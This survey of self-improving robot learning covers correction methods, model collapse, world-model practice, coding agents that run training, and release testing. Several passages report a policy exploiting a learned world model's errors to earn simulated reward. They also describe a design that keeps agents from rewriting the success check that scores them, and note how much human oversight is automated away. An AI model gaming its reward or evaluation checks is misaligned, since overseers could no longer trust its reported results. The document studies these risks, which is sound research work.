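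*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study of robotic chess, found no clear benefit from practice. In each of two rounds, a new policy trained on the demonstrations plus the previous policy's attempts. Neither filtered fine-tuning nor three variants with advantage labels improved on behaviour cloning by more than test noise. The policy did respond to the labels, succeeding 30% of the time with the positive label and 24% with the negative one. Adding about 1,000 coached attempts also brought no consistent gain, so corrections may not help.

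### Adding recoveries to the data

An operator's corrections are the most direct source of recoveries, as in RECAP. Amin and colleagues call this human-gated DAgger because the operator decides when to step in. Correcting the robot this way is much more practical than labelling 50 commands a second.

*RaC* (2025) adds two rules for operators. An operator who takes over must first return the robot to a familiar position and then complete the step that went wrong, and the attempt ends when the intervention does. The training data includes only the human part of each corrected attempt, along with whole attempts in which nobody intervened.

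Leaving out the policy's part matters because it contains the mistake. Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, point out that training on a whole repaired attempt would teach the policy both the mistake and the repair. Their system replaces the operator with a library of short skills, such as picking up an object or sweeping. People demonstrate these skills in advance, and the system then repairs attempts as follows:

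1. A learned detector checks the camera images and the policy's next 16 actions for signs of trouble.
2. A vision-language model identifies the stage that needs repair, and the matching skill takes over.
3. The vision-language model checks the result. The skill can retry up to three times per attempt before the system discards the attempt.
4. The next policy trains on the accepted repairs and the original demonstrations.

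The team tested this on four real tasks: stacking cubes, putting tape in a drawer, preparing coffee and sweeping up blocks. The policies improved over successive rounds when acting without help, including one that had failed every initial test. People still had to reset the scenes. *RoboEvo²* (2026) also trains on successful continuations from the state in which the policy failed, and it keeps the smoothest success from each group of similar attempts.

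### Dynamics-Guided Action Correction

In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate corrections after an attempt ends, using only its recording. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), uses the policy, a dynamics model that predicts how the scene will look after a chunk of 30 actions, and a value model that estimates how close that scene is to success. The team pretrained all three on about a million samples of human video, then adapted the dynamics and value models with about 400 attempts the robot made on its own in three hours.

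For each moment in a failed attempt, DGAC searches the successful attempts for a moment with similar predicted progress and a similar camera image. If nothing matches well enough, it makes no correction. Otherwise, it generates several candidate actions by blending what the policy would do in the two situations:

$$v_n=v(o_t)+w_n\big[v(\tilde o_t)-v(o_t)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which flow matching shifts random numbers towards an action, $o_t$ is the failed situation and $\tilde o_t$ is the successful one. The weight $w_n$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1. As it increases, the action moves from close to the policy's usual choice towards what the policy would do in the successful situation. The dynamics model predicts the result of each candidate action, and the candidate with the highest predicted value replaces the original action in the training data.

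Each task began with 25 human demonstrations, followed by two rounds of 20 attempts. Across seven real tasks on two kinds of robot, average success rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks for the Stretch mobile robot, it rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two, and no task got worse in the second round. Each five-task average comes from 75 trials, 15 per task, so the results for single tasks are rough.

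To test the corrections directly, the team put the robot back into 30 failed situations and tried three candidates in each. It recovered 19 times with the top-ranked candidate, ten times with the median one and once with the lowest. The team then trained policies on the same recordings from the five Stretch tasks, but with different corrections:

| Correction used for training | Average success |
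|---|---|
| None | 62.7% |
| Highest predicted value | 85.3% |
| Median predicted value | 57.3% |
| Random candidate | 52.0% |
| Lowest predicted value | 48.0% |

About half of the total improvement therefore came without any corrections. Good corrections accounted for the rest, but poor ones gave worse results than no corrections, so DGAC depends on its dynamics and value models, which can be wrong. In eight of the 37 failed attempts the team examined, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. In those eight attempts, DGAC still used 18% of the frames after the error for training, and such frames made up about 7% of all its corrections.

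The method works best for small errors. It used 55% of the frames after a small deviation but only 24% after a larger one, because fewer successful situations matched. It also corrects only short movements. People supplied no corrective actions, but they reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

### CoachSI

Some failures need a different instruction rather than a new movement. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied robots in simulated kitchens that could perform each step of a long task but stopped partway through. For example, a robot might pick up a mug and then do nothing useful with it. When the team restarted two policies from 500 such stalled states with the original instruction, 97% of the continuations made no further progress within 320 steps.

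Replacing that instruction with the correct next step made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. These figures imply an increase from about 3% to 13%, so most stalls continued.

CoachSI uses a vision-language model as a coach only to collect training data. The model selects each step from a list prepared for the task, and the policy carries it out. The system keeps the successful attempts and replaces their step-by-step instructions with the original instruction, such as "pick the croissant and place it on the pan, then turn on the stove". The next policy therefore learns to complete the whole task without a coach.

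The team fine-tuned a world action model, a policy that predicts future camera images along with its actions. They updated only the part that predicts images, so the policy learned what should happen next without changing how it turns those predictions into movements. Each version drew 80% of its training samples from the same human demonstrations and 20% from one of the sources below. The team tested each version in 1,080 attempts across 18 tasks in unfamiliar kitchens.

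| Source of the other 20% | Success without a coach |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9% |
| Successes with a coach that saw camera images | 56.8% |
| Successes with a coach that read the simulator's state | 59.3% |

The 56.8% result is more relevant to real robots because the better coach received a text description of the state of the robot and objects. When the team pooled a second training run with the first, the better coach's advantage over the policy's own successes fell from 7.3 points to 5.5. Keeping the original step-by-step instructions in the training data gave only 51.7%.

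A third of the coached successes began in states from which the policy had failed on its own, which helps explain why training on them improved the policy more than training on its unaided successes did. Coaching was less useful as a permanent aid than as a source of training data. When the image-based coach kept giving instructions during the test, the original policy succeeded only 41.9% of the time, because the coach also interrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

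DGAC can supply a movement that the policy did not make, while CoachSI can only prompt skills that the policy already has. DGAC's results come from real robots, but nobody has yet shown that CoachSI works outside simulation.

### How mistakes pass from one round to the next

Suppose a policy drops an apple into a bowl from too high in 20% of its attempts and sets it down gently in the rest. The success detector accepts 90% of the drops but only 80% of the gentle placements, perhaps because the gripper sometimes hides the apple. If each round trains only on the latest accepted attempts, the odds of dropping the apple grow by a factor of 90/80 per round. After ten rounds, the policy will drop it 45% of the time. If the detector accepts both equally often, the share will stay at 20%, because filtering removes only faults that make an attempt less likely to be accepted.

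Even a small rise in the error rate per step matters on long tasks. With an error rate of 0.001, a policy completes 200 steps without a mistake 82% of the time. If the next policy's rate is 0.002, this falls to 67%. Over 1,000 steps, the same change in error rate lowers it from 37% to 14%. The weaker policy will also collect fewer successes for the following round.

Mistakes can carry over from one round to the next through the recordings or through the policy's parameters. RECAP prevents them from carrying over through the parameters by starting each round from the pretrained model. In every loop that trains on practice data, mistakes can still carry over through the recordings, although older demonstrations can dilute those recordings.

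Researchers have measured single steps of this inheritance on real robots. For example, policies copied detours from demonstrations, and a generalist copied early releases from its RLDG teacher. These results do not show that a habit grows over many rounds. If each generation kept 90% of the previous one's detour, as in the Maniformer team's test, only 59% of the original detour would remain after five generations. A habit would spread only if something favoured it, such as the biased detector in the apple example, or if new mistakes of the same kind kept appearing.

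The clearest evidence of damage building up over several rounds comes from simulation. In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of OpenVLA on two LIBERO suites, with each policy collecting the data for its successor. In one case, success fell from 58.5% to 7% when they accepted every update from a poor behaviour-cloning procedure. They also tested a gate that kept a new policy only if it did at least as well as the old one in 200 simulated tests. After six rounds, success was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with the gate than without it.

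The simulator labelled every attempt correctly, so false successes did not cause this collapse. A policy can therefore get steadily worse from round to round even when it copies only real successes. Because each round also started from the previous policy's parameters, the experiment does not show how much of the decline came from the data and how much from the inherited parameters.

Collecting data with the latest policy helped when the training procedure was better. Wang and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts from the same starting arrangement. After 12 rounds, with the gate in place, success was 7 to 9 points higher when the latest policy collected the data than when the original policy collected all of it.

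Evidence from real robots covers fewer rounds and is harder to interpret. DGAC improved over two rounds despite some bad corrections. In the fleet experiments, the losses with the smallest fleets may have had other causes, such as forgetting. None of these experiments followed one bad habit through several generations of a generalist, so the claim that such a habit would spread is an inference from the apple arithmetic and from measurements of single copying steps.

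## Drift of the training data over repeated rounds

The training data can change from round to round even if no single mistake spreads. A growing share of the recordings may come from easy starting positions, or the recordings may show fewer ways of doing a task with each round. Some loops also train the policy on attempts generated by a learned model, and these can differ from what would happen on a real robot.

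### How easy starts crowd out hard ones

Suppose half of a robot's attempts start with a mug in the open, where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and half start with the mug against a wall, where it succeeds 10% of the time. In 100 attempts, the policy succeeds 45 times from easy starts and five times from hard ones, so 90% of the accepted recordings show easy starts.

If people keep placing half of the mugs against the wall, half of the next batch of attempts will again be hard. The imbalance grows only if the accepted recordings also influence where later attempts begin, for example when developers copy starting scenes from successful recordings. The second batch would then have 90% easy starts, and those starts would produce about 99% of its successes. The measured success rate would rise from 50% to 82%, even though the policy had not improved.

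If a robot starts each attempt where the last one ended, its training data can drift toward situations it cannot handle. For example, a mug that it cannot move away from the wall stays there until someone steps in, and that intervention also affects the data. Han and colleagues point out that restoring only convenient arrangements keeps the robot practising but can leave out the failures it needs to learn from.

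If a round produces 45 easy successes and five hard ones, developers can correct the balance during training by sampling each hard success nine times as often as each easy one. RoboCat's team did something similar when they sampled all task variations equally. But sampling the hard successes more often repeats the same five recordings, and the policy may memorise them.

Extra practice from hard starting positions produces new recordings. FIND, which favours tasks with low recent success rates, would give hard starts 90% of the attempts if it applied its rule to starting positions. In 100 attempts, the policy would then succeed nine times from hard starts and nine times from easy ones. The accepted data would be balanced, but the policy would succeed only 18 times, instead of 50 with an even split of attempts.

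### Model collapse

Most of the theory about repeated training comes from research on text and image generators. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on the output of the previous generation. The models first lose rare outputs, which is called early collapse, and by late collapse their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

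One cause is that a finite batch of data may leave out a rare action, which then disappears for good. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens. If an item appears $\lambda$ times in the original data and each round replaces all the data, the probability that the item survives $k$ rounds is at least

$$1-e^{-\lambda/k}$$

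A grip that appears five times in the first batch therefore has at least a 39% chance of still appearing in the data after ten rounds, and one that appears 50 times has a chance of over 99%.

Continuous quantities, such as the height at which a gripper closes, lose variety as well. Suppose a program fits a normal distribution to $n$ samples by maximum likelihood, draws $n$ new samples from it and fits again. Each fit slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the samples' own average. After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is

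$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples and 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance remains on average. A few runs with unusually large variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. Shumailov and colleagues used a formula that corrects the underestimate of the variance, so the expected variance stays the same, but they proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run with probability 1. Suresh and colleagues found that this takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round.

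Imperfect models and training methods can speed up the loss of variation. For example, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that common training objectives push a model towards the average of its data, which smooths out fine variation.

### Replacing old data or adding to them

Collapse depends heavily on whether new data replace the old or join them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two for linear regression, where each new model trains on data that earlier models generated. If each round replaces the data, the test error after $n$ rounds is

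$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If the data accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ is the number of input variables and $T$ is the number of samples added per round. After ten rounds, the error is ten times its initial level with replacement but only 1.55 times with accumulation, where it always stays below 1.65 times. It stays bounded because the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the dataset when they arrive, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as it would with replacement.

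Experiments with small language models gave similar results. Their error on real text rose when each generation's synthetic stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the stories were added to that data. Dataset size was only part of the reason. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data each time but let the synthetic dataset grow as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

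Even with accumulated data, a model that generated faces kept major differences, such as gender, but stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

### How far the theory applies to robots

RoboCat adds new recordings to its dataset each round and never removes any, so it matches the safer case. However, the bound for linear regression does not transfer directly, because only part of what a robot records comes from its policy. The policy chooses the actions, but the camera images show what really happened. The theory therefore applies more closely to the variety of actions than to the physical results.

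The aims also differ, since a robot should stop using strategies that fail, whereas a text generator gets worse if it stops producing some kinds of human writing. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on selected outputs leaves only the highest-scoring ones, provided the model copies the selected data exactly and no other data is mixed in. Outputs that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions relative to each other, so selecting for success need not remove a second strategy that works just as well.

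In practice, two strategies rarely have the same success rate. Suppose a robot tries to open drawers by pulling the handle in half of its attempts, which works 80% of the time, and by hooking a finger behind the edge in the other half, which works 75% of the time. If each round trains only on the latest successes, the robot will pull the handle in 66% of attempts after ten rounds and in 87% after 30. Its success rate on these drawers will improve slightly, but it will hook the edge in only 13% of attempts, and it would need that method for a drawer without a handle.

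Filtering causes another problem if the judge makes mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses loops in which an outside verifier accepts or rejects each output. Filtering reduces random error but adds the verifier's bias. The model can improve at first, but it eventually converges on whatever the verifier treats as correct. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens.

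Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on a model that generates handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output, its digits looked about as sharp as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degenerated. In a robot loop, the success detector acts as the verifier. If it counts a slightly open drawer as closed, the policy may learn over many rounds to leave drawers that way.

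The amount of new data may also matter. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that a model trained on a constant amount of filtered data per round first improved and then got worse. When the amount increased each round, performance changed more smoothly and generally rose, although very long fine-tuning could still lower it.

Most of the robot studies mainly measure success rates and throughput, which makes it hard to tell whether policies lose variety in practice. A policy that has dropped one of two good strategies can score higher than before on familiar objects. In simulated experiments by Korniak and colleagues, filtered fine-tuning on 64 tasks made π0.5 better at those tasks but worse with unseen objects. The decline could be due to lost variety or to forgetting.

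### Keeping older data in the mix

Even a small share of original data can help. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, their language model got only slightly worse. (That version also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.)

For a robot, the original data are usually demonstrations. If half of the training samples in the drawer example always come from the original demonstrations, which show the two methods equally often, the share of handle pulls settles at about 52% instead of rising towards 100%. The same mixture also limits useful change. If the edge method succeeded only 20% of the time, the robot would still use it in about 30% of attempts, however many rounds it practised. Ferbach and colleagues proved a similar trade-off: mixing in reference data keeps the model close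 to that data while still allowing some improvement.

RECAP also keeps the demonstrations and all earlier attempts at a task, so its value function changes as the dataset grows. Amin and colleagues explain that the value function first estimates how well the demonstrators would do, and later how well a mixture of demonstrators and policies would do. The same movement can therefore receive a different label in a later round.

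Old recordings can also become outdated. Han and colleagues note that wear or a change in calibration can cause a grasp that once worked to fail, even if the software hasn't changed. This failure can show up in new demonstrations, corrections or attempts, but not in a fixed archive.

### Restarting from the pretrained model

RECAP restarts training from the pretrained networks in each round. Amin and colleagues found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds, but they think continuing from the latest model might also work well. They did not report a direct comparison of the two.

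Restarting prevents small, unwanted changes to the parameters from building up. Han and colleagues point out that repeated training can make a neural network less able to learn new things, so restarting may also keep the policy easier to train. The main drawback is that the policy has to relearn everything in the task's data each round.

Restarting each round from a pretrained model does not correct the data. In the language-model experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, each training cycle also started from a pretrained model, but quality still fell when new text replaced the old. RECAP both restarts this way and keeps all the data, so its results do not show how much each contributes.

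### Staying close to a reference policy

Training can also penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. $D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

A penalty for departing from a reference policy limits drift over many rounds only if the reference stays fixed. In the drawer example, no single round changes the share of handle pulls by more than two percentage points, but 30 rounds change it by 37. A penalty relative to the previous policy would allow this shift, while a penalty relative to the first policy would grow with the shift. *Learning while Deploying* used a fixed copy of the demonstration-trained policy as the reference for its fleet. In RECAP, the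 reference is the mixture of people and policies that produced the data, so it changes as attempts accumulate.

### Selecting for variety

Developers can instead change what the filter rewards. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that selecting outputs with several reward functions can lead to a stable mixture, even without adding real data. A robot's developers might select some attempts for speed and others for gentle handling. The result is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions. In the drawer example, one of the rewards would have to favour the edge method to protect it.

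### Practising inside a learned world model

A world model predicts what the cameras will show after the robot carries out a given action. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy chooses again. The policy can practice this way without resets or any risk of breaking things. But a world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict success too often.

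Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, improve a policy and a world model in turn. They started with π0.5, fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations for each of five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy makes 50 attempts at each kind of task on a real arm, and the team labels each one as a success or failure.
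2. The world model trains on all the real attempts so far, mixed with the large robot dataset used in its pretraining.
3. The policy makes 500 simulated attempts at each kind of task inside the world model, starting from images in real recordings.
4. A vision-language model, which the team fine-tuned on the labels from the first round, picks out the successes.
5. The policy trains on the real and simulated successes.

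After two rounds, the average success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points. The simulated attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points, so most of the improvement came from the real attempts that followed the demonstrations. On the drawing task, the policy did worse when the team halved the number of simulated attempts or left out the real successes.

Training on the policy's real attempts also made the world model much more accurate. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the model and checked 50 short clips in which the robot touched an object. When the model had been trained only on demonstrations after its pretraining, it showed success in 11 of the 20 clips that had really ended in failure. After training on the policy's attempts as well, it did so in only one, but it missed four of the 30 real successes instead of two.

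This improvement matters most for weak policies. Suppose a policy would succeed on a real robot in 20% of its attempts, and the filter accepts every attempt that looks successful in the world model. About 70% of the accepted attempts would have failed on the robot at the first set of error rates, compared with about 19% at the second. These percentages are rough because they are based on so few clips.

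A good world model can also help with starting positions from which the policy rarely succeeds. If the policy succeeds from a certain position only 10% of the time, 500 simulated attempts from there should produce about 50 successes. Guo and colleagues used the world model this way to find successful continuations from scenes where the real robot had failed.

### World-VLA-Loop

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning inside a world model instead of copying successes. The world model predicts the next images and whether the task has succeeded. It trains on successes and near-successes, in which the robot narrowly fails. The policy makes simulated attempts in groups of eight, and GRPO makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The improved policy then makes real attempts, which the team adds to the world model's training data.

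On real tasks, the full world model generated images showing the correct outcome in 90% of test cases, compared with 54% when the team left out the near-successes.

The team ran two rounds on two real tasks and tested each policy 30 times per task:

| Task | Before practice | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

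The second round added four successes in 30 attempts on each task, which could be due to chance. The improvement over both rounds, from 12 successes in 60 attempts to 31, is much clearer. As in RECAP, Liu and colleagues restarted the policy and the world model from earlier versions in each round.

The method still requires a lot of computation. One reinforcement learning run takes 25 to 35 hours, and generating 24 frames takes about six seconds on a machine with Nvidia H100 chips. The generated video becomes badly blurred after about 300 frames, so the team left longer tasks for future work.

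### Why a policy exploits the world model's errors

After the first round of *World-VLA-Loop*, the policy sometimes moved the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. The first world model simulated this movement inaccurately, so training rewarded it. After the team added real attempts by this policy to the data, the second world model simulated such movements more accurately, and the next policy pushed more precisely.

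Reinforcement learning inside a world model can exploit the model's errors without being designed to find them. Suppose a proper push succeeds 50% of the time both in reality and in the world model, while another movement never works in reality but succeeds 70% of the time in the world model. Training will favour the second movement, so the simulated success rate will rise from 50% to 70% while the real one falls to zero.

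More practice inside the same world model makes this worse, because the policy tries more movements and keeps those with the highest predicted reward. The policy's behaviour also drifts from the world model's training data, which makes the predictions less reliable. Han and colleagues therefore warn that realistic video does not prove that a world model provides useful practice.

VLAW reduces this risk somewhat because it trains the policy to imitate successful attempts, which changes the policy less aggressively than reinforcement learning does. But the policy can still learn from a failed attempt that was labeled a success. For example, if the world model and the success judge both rely on camera images, both may treat a plug as fully inserted when it only looks that way. A force sensor could detect this error, but generating more video would not.

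In both *VLAW* and *World-VLA-Loop*, the world model trains on recordings of real attempts and never on its own generated video. The world model, at least, therefore avoids the kind of loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. Real attempts can correct its errors only if they include the movements that the latest policy has started to make, so each round needs new attempts.

### How many rounds researchers have run

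| Experiment | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCat | 1 | No second round |
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | 2 | Success passed 90% in round 1, and round 2 mainly increased speed |
| RECAP, boxes | 2 | Success rose in both rounds; throughput fell, then reached twice its starting level |
| DGAC, five tasks on a mobile robot | 2 | Success rose from 41.3% to 76.0%, then to 85.3% |
| VLAW | 2 | Success rose by 39.2 points in total |
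| World-VLA-Loop | 2 | Success rose in both rounds on both real tasks |
| Robotic chess | 2 | No clear benefit |
| Hanging up tape, filtered fine-tuning | 3 | No improvement |
| Six simulated tasks, filtered fine-tuning | 10–20 | Gains usually levelled off |
| Gated updates in simulation | Up to 12 | Without the gate, one policy fell from 58.5% to 7% |

No real-robot experiment in the table ran more than three rounds. Gains often shrank in the second round, but this does not prove that the data had drifted, because a better policy has fewer failures left to remove. DGAC's failure rate fell by 59% in the first round, from 58.7% to 24.0%, and by 39% in the second, to 14.7%. World-VLA-Loop's failure rate fell by 27% and then 21% with the cup, and by 18% and then 22% with the cube.

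Random loss of variety is unlikely to explain a sudden decline after a few rounds. Under the simple Gaussian theory, with several hundred attempts per round, random loss would take hundreds of rounds to remove most of the variety. Biased selection, a poor training procedure or an inaccurate world model can cause a decline much sooner.

Two rounds may also be too few to reveal a decline. For example, the language model that trained on its own mathematics problems got worse only after round 4.

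## What people still control, and how each round is tested

In most of the loops described so far, software runs the robots' practice, while people choose the tasks, start and stop the robots, and decide when to install a new policy. RoboCat worked this way. When discussing safety, Bousmalis and colleagues stress that its self-improvement was "not autonomous" and that it did not learn while the robots interacted with the physical world. A bad update therefore could not affect a robot until the developers chose to run it.

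Bousmalis and colleagues see risks in the loop because it partly works like reinforcement learning, which has known safety problems, and because transferring skills between types of robot can cause unwanted movements, such as a motor responding too forcefully. They also worry that people will trust a robot too much because it has a body and imitates human movements.

Later systems automated more of these decisions. In RECAP, people judged every attempt and chose when to take over, whereas FIND used a vision-language model to judge attempts and software to pick the next task. *Learning while Deploying* also installed new policies automatically, too often for anyone to test each version first. Its remaining safeguards were the fixed reference policy and the operators.

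### Coding agents that run the experiments

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) handed the training process itself to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Eight two-armed robots each had their own agent. People took part in a setup stage, in which the agents wrote three kinds of program for each task:

- Safety limits restrict how the arms can move. Crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure and triggers a reset.
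- A success check scores each attempt. People supply a few minutes of example successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the check must be.
- A reset routine puts the parts back, and can place the robot just before the hardest step.

The agents revised these programs in response to human feedback. The programs then stayed fixed, so an agent could not raise its score by rewriting the success check.

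In the second stage, the agents worked without people. Each agent received a goal, such as 50 successes in a row, then read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robot and studied the results. The agents shared their code and adopted one another's best ideas. They could run commands without asking permission and had unrestricted internet access.

The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into holes four millimetres wide and cutting a zip tie. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. All three kinds of agent learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed at the task on real robots.

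The 99% figure allows eight retries. If eight tries were independent, a 44% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 99% overall. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because recovering from a failed try is important in delicate work, but it is a poor guide to how often the first try succeeds. Fifty successes in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a policy with a 97% success rate would achieve this in about one of every five sets of 50.

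### Deciding whether to train at all

In *AdaRSI*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent another decision, whether a failure calls for training at all. A robot may fail to pick up a bottle because its policy has not learned the movement, or because the agent called the policy from a bad position or with an unclear instruction. Training is an expensive way to fix a bad instruction, so the agent first tries to use the existing policy better:

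1. It writes tools and a procedure that divide the task into steps and call a frozen VLA for them.
2. When a step stays unreliable, it tries other instructions, starting positions and approaches.
3. If none of these works, it collects successful attempts at that step, using the VLA or a program it writes itself.
4. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the VLA on these attempts and keeps the data only if the copy beats the original in validation tests.
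5. It trains one specialist on the accepted data from all tasks. The procedure calls the specialist for the steps that needed training and the original VLA for the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 16 unfamiliar multi-step kitchen tasks in simulation. The VLA alone succeeded 4.6% of the time. Better procedures raised the success rate to 9.9%, and a final round with the specialist raised it to 13.3%. A version that trained the VLA on every manipulation step reached 11.1% and used almost three times as much computing time.

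The net gain in the final round came entirely from one task, sorting bottles for recycling, where the success rate rose from 0% to 54%. Gains and losses on the other 15 tasks cancelled out. Seven improved, two stayed the same and six got worse, including washing fruit, where the success rate fell from 48% to 32%.

On a real humanoid robot, the original policy sometimes knocked over a cola bottle. The agent identified picking up a fallen bottle as a useful skill, wrote a program to do it, recorded 20 demonstrations and trained a separate specialist on them. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in 94.7% of 150 trials, compared with 92.0% when the agent had improved only the procedures. The difference is four successes, which could be due to chance.

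| Decision | RoboCat | ENPIRE | AdaRSI in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to learn | People | People | People, but the agent picks the steps to train |
| Whether an attempt succeeded | Detectors trained on human labels; people count the final results | A program that agents write with human feedback | The simulator |
| When to stop | People | Agents, once they reach the goal | People fix the number of rounds |
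| How to train | People | Agents | People choose the method; the agent chooses the data and length |
| Which version to use | People | Agents | The agent |

### Is the policy improving, or the process that trains it?

A robot that gets better at folding shirts has not necessarily become better at learning. Han and colleagues separate the two by writing $x_t$ for the policy and other skills the system retains after round $t$, and $\varphi_t$ for the process that improves them:

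$$x_{t+1}=U_{\varphi_t}(x_t,D_t),\qquad \varphi_{t+1}=R(\varphi_t,x_t,D_t)$$

$D_t$ is the experience from that round, $U$ produces the next policy and $R$ revises the process. In RoboCat, only $x$ changed. If a system detected that its data contained too few examples of objects slipping, changed its rule for collecting data and kept using the new rule, $\varphi$ would change too.

Han and colleagues then define four levels of evidence:

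| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during an attempt | Feedback changes its behaviour, but the change disappears at the reset |
| L1 | The robot has gained a lasting skill | Later, independent attempts go better |
| L2 | The system has revised its own training process | The system produced the revision, and later training used it |
| L3 | The revised process is better | It brings larger gains from the same starting policy, with the same resources, in independent tests |

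The levels describe what an experiment has shown, so one system can provide evidence at several levels. The RoboCat and RECAP experiments provide L1 evidence. ENPIRE reaches L2 because its agents changed the training code and used the changes in later training. The agents also wrote notes on what they had learned from inserting pins, and agents given these notes then inserted a graphics card with a high success rate. That could be a step towards L3, but the paper's main text does not compare these agents with others that had the same time and no notes.

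For L3, Han and colleagues measure the gain $G$ that a process brings from a shared starting policy $x_0$ within a budget $B$, and compare the revised process $\varphi'$ with the old one:

$$G(\varphi)=J\big(U^{B}_{\varphi}(x_0)\big)-J(x_0),\qquad \Delta G=\mathbb{E}\big[G(\varphi')-G(\varphi)\big]$$

$J$ is performance on tasks that neither the old nor the revised process used for development. Suppose the starting policy succeeds 60% of the time, the old process raises this to 75% and the revised one raises it to 80%. The gains are 15 and 20 points, so $\Delta G$ is 5 points. It would also be 5 points if the old process lowered success to 50% and the revised one lowered it to 55%, so the revised process must also improve on the starting policy.

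If both processes train on the same recordings, the results show which one uses data better. If each collects its own data within the same limits, the results also show whether it selects useful practice.

AdaRSI's comparison with the version that trained every step comes close to this design. Both started from the same VLA, and selective training achieved more with fewer resources. But people designed the selective training, whereas L3 requires the system to have produced the better process itself.

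### Testing a new policy before release

A release test should include old tasks, to detect forgetting, and tasks left out of training, to check whether the new skill transfers. It should also record unsafe behaviour, since a robot can put a mug on a shelf and still hit the shelf on the way.

Han and colleagues warn that a test stops being independent once its results influence training. Choosing the best of several policies causes a similar problem. If ten saved copies all have a true success rate of 80% and developers test each one 25 times, the best copy will score about 91% on average by luck. RoboCat's developers avoided this by giving the chosen copy a separate test of 100 attempts.

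Detecting a small loss takes far more than 100 attempts. To distinguish success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 90% and 85%, the result is about 680 attempts per policy.

| Old policy | New policy | Attempts needed per policy |
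|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | about 3,800 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |

With 100 attempts per policy, developers would detect a drop in success rate from 90% to 85% less than one time in five. In about one comparison in six, the worse policy would score at least as well as the better one. Even AdaRSI's 16-point drop in washing fruit is uncertain, because each version had only 50 trials. If the true success rate had not changed, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten.

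Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of attempts needed. If the policies get different results from only 11% of the positions, about 340 positions are enough to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one. Starting positions are easy to repeat in simulation but harder on a real robot, where nobody can put every object back in exactly the same place. Attempts on one robot in one afternoon may also share the same lighting or worn gripper, so they provide less information than independent attempts would.

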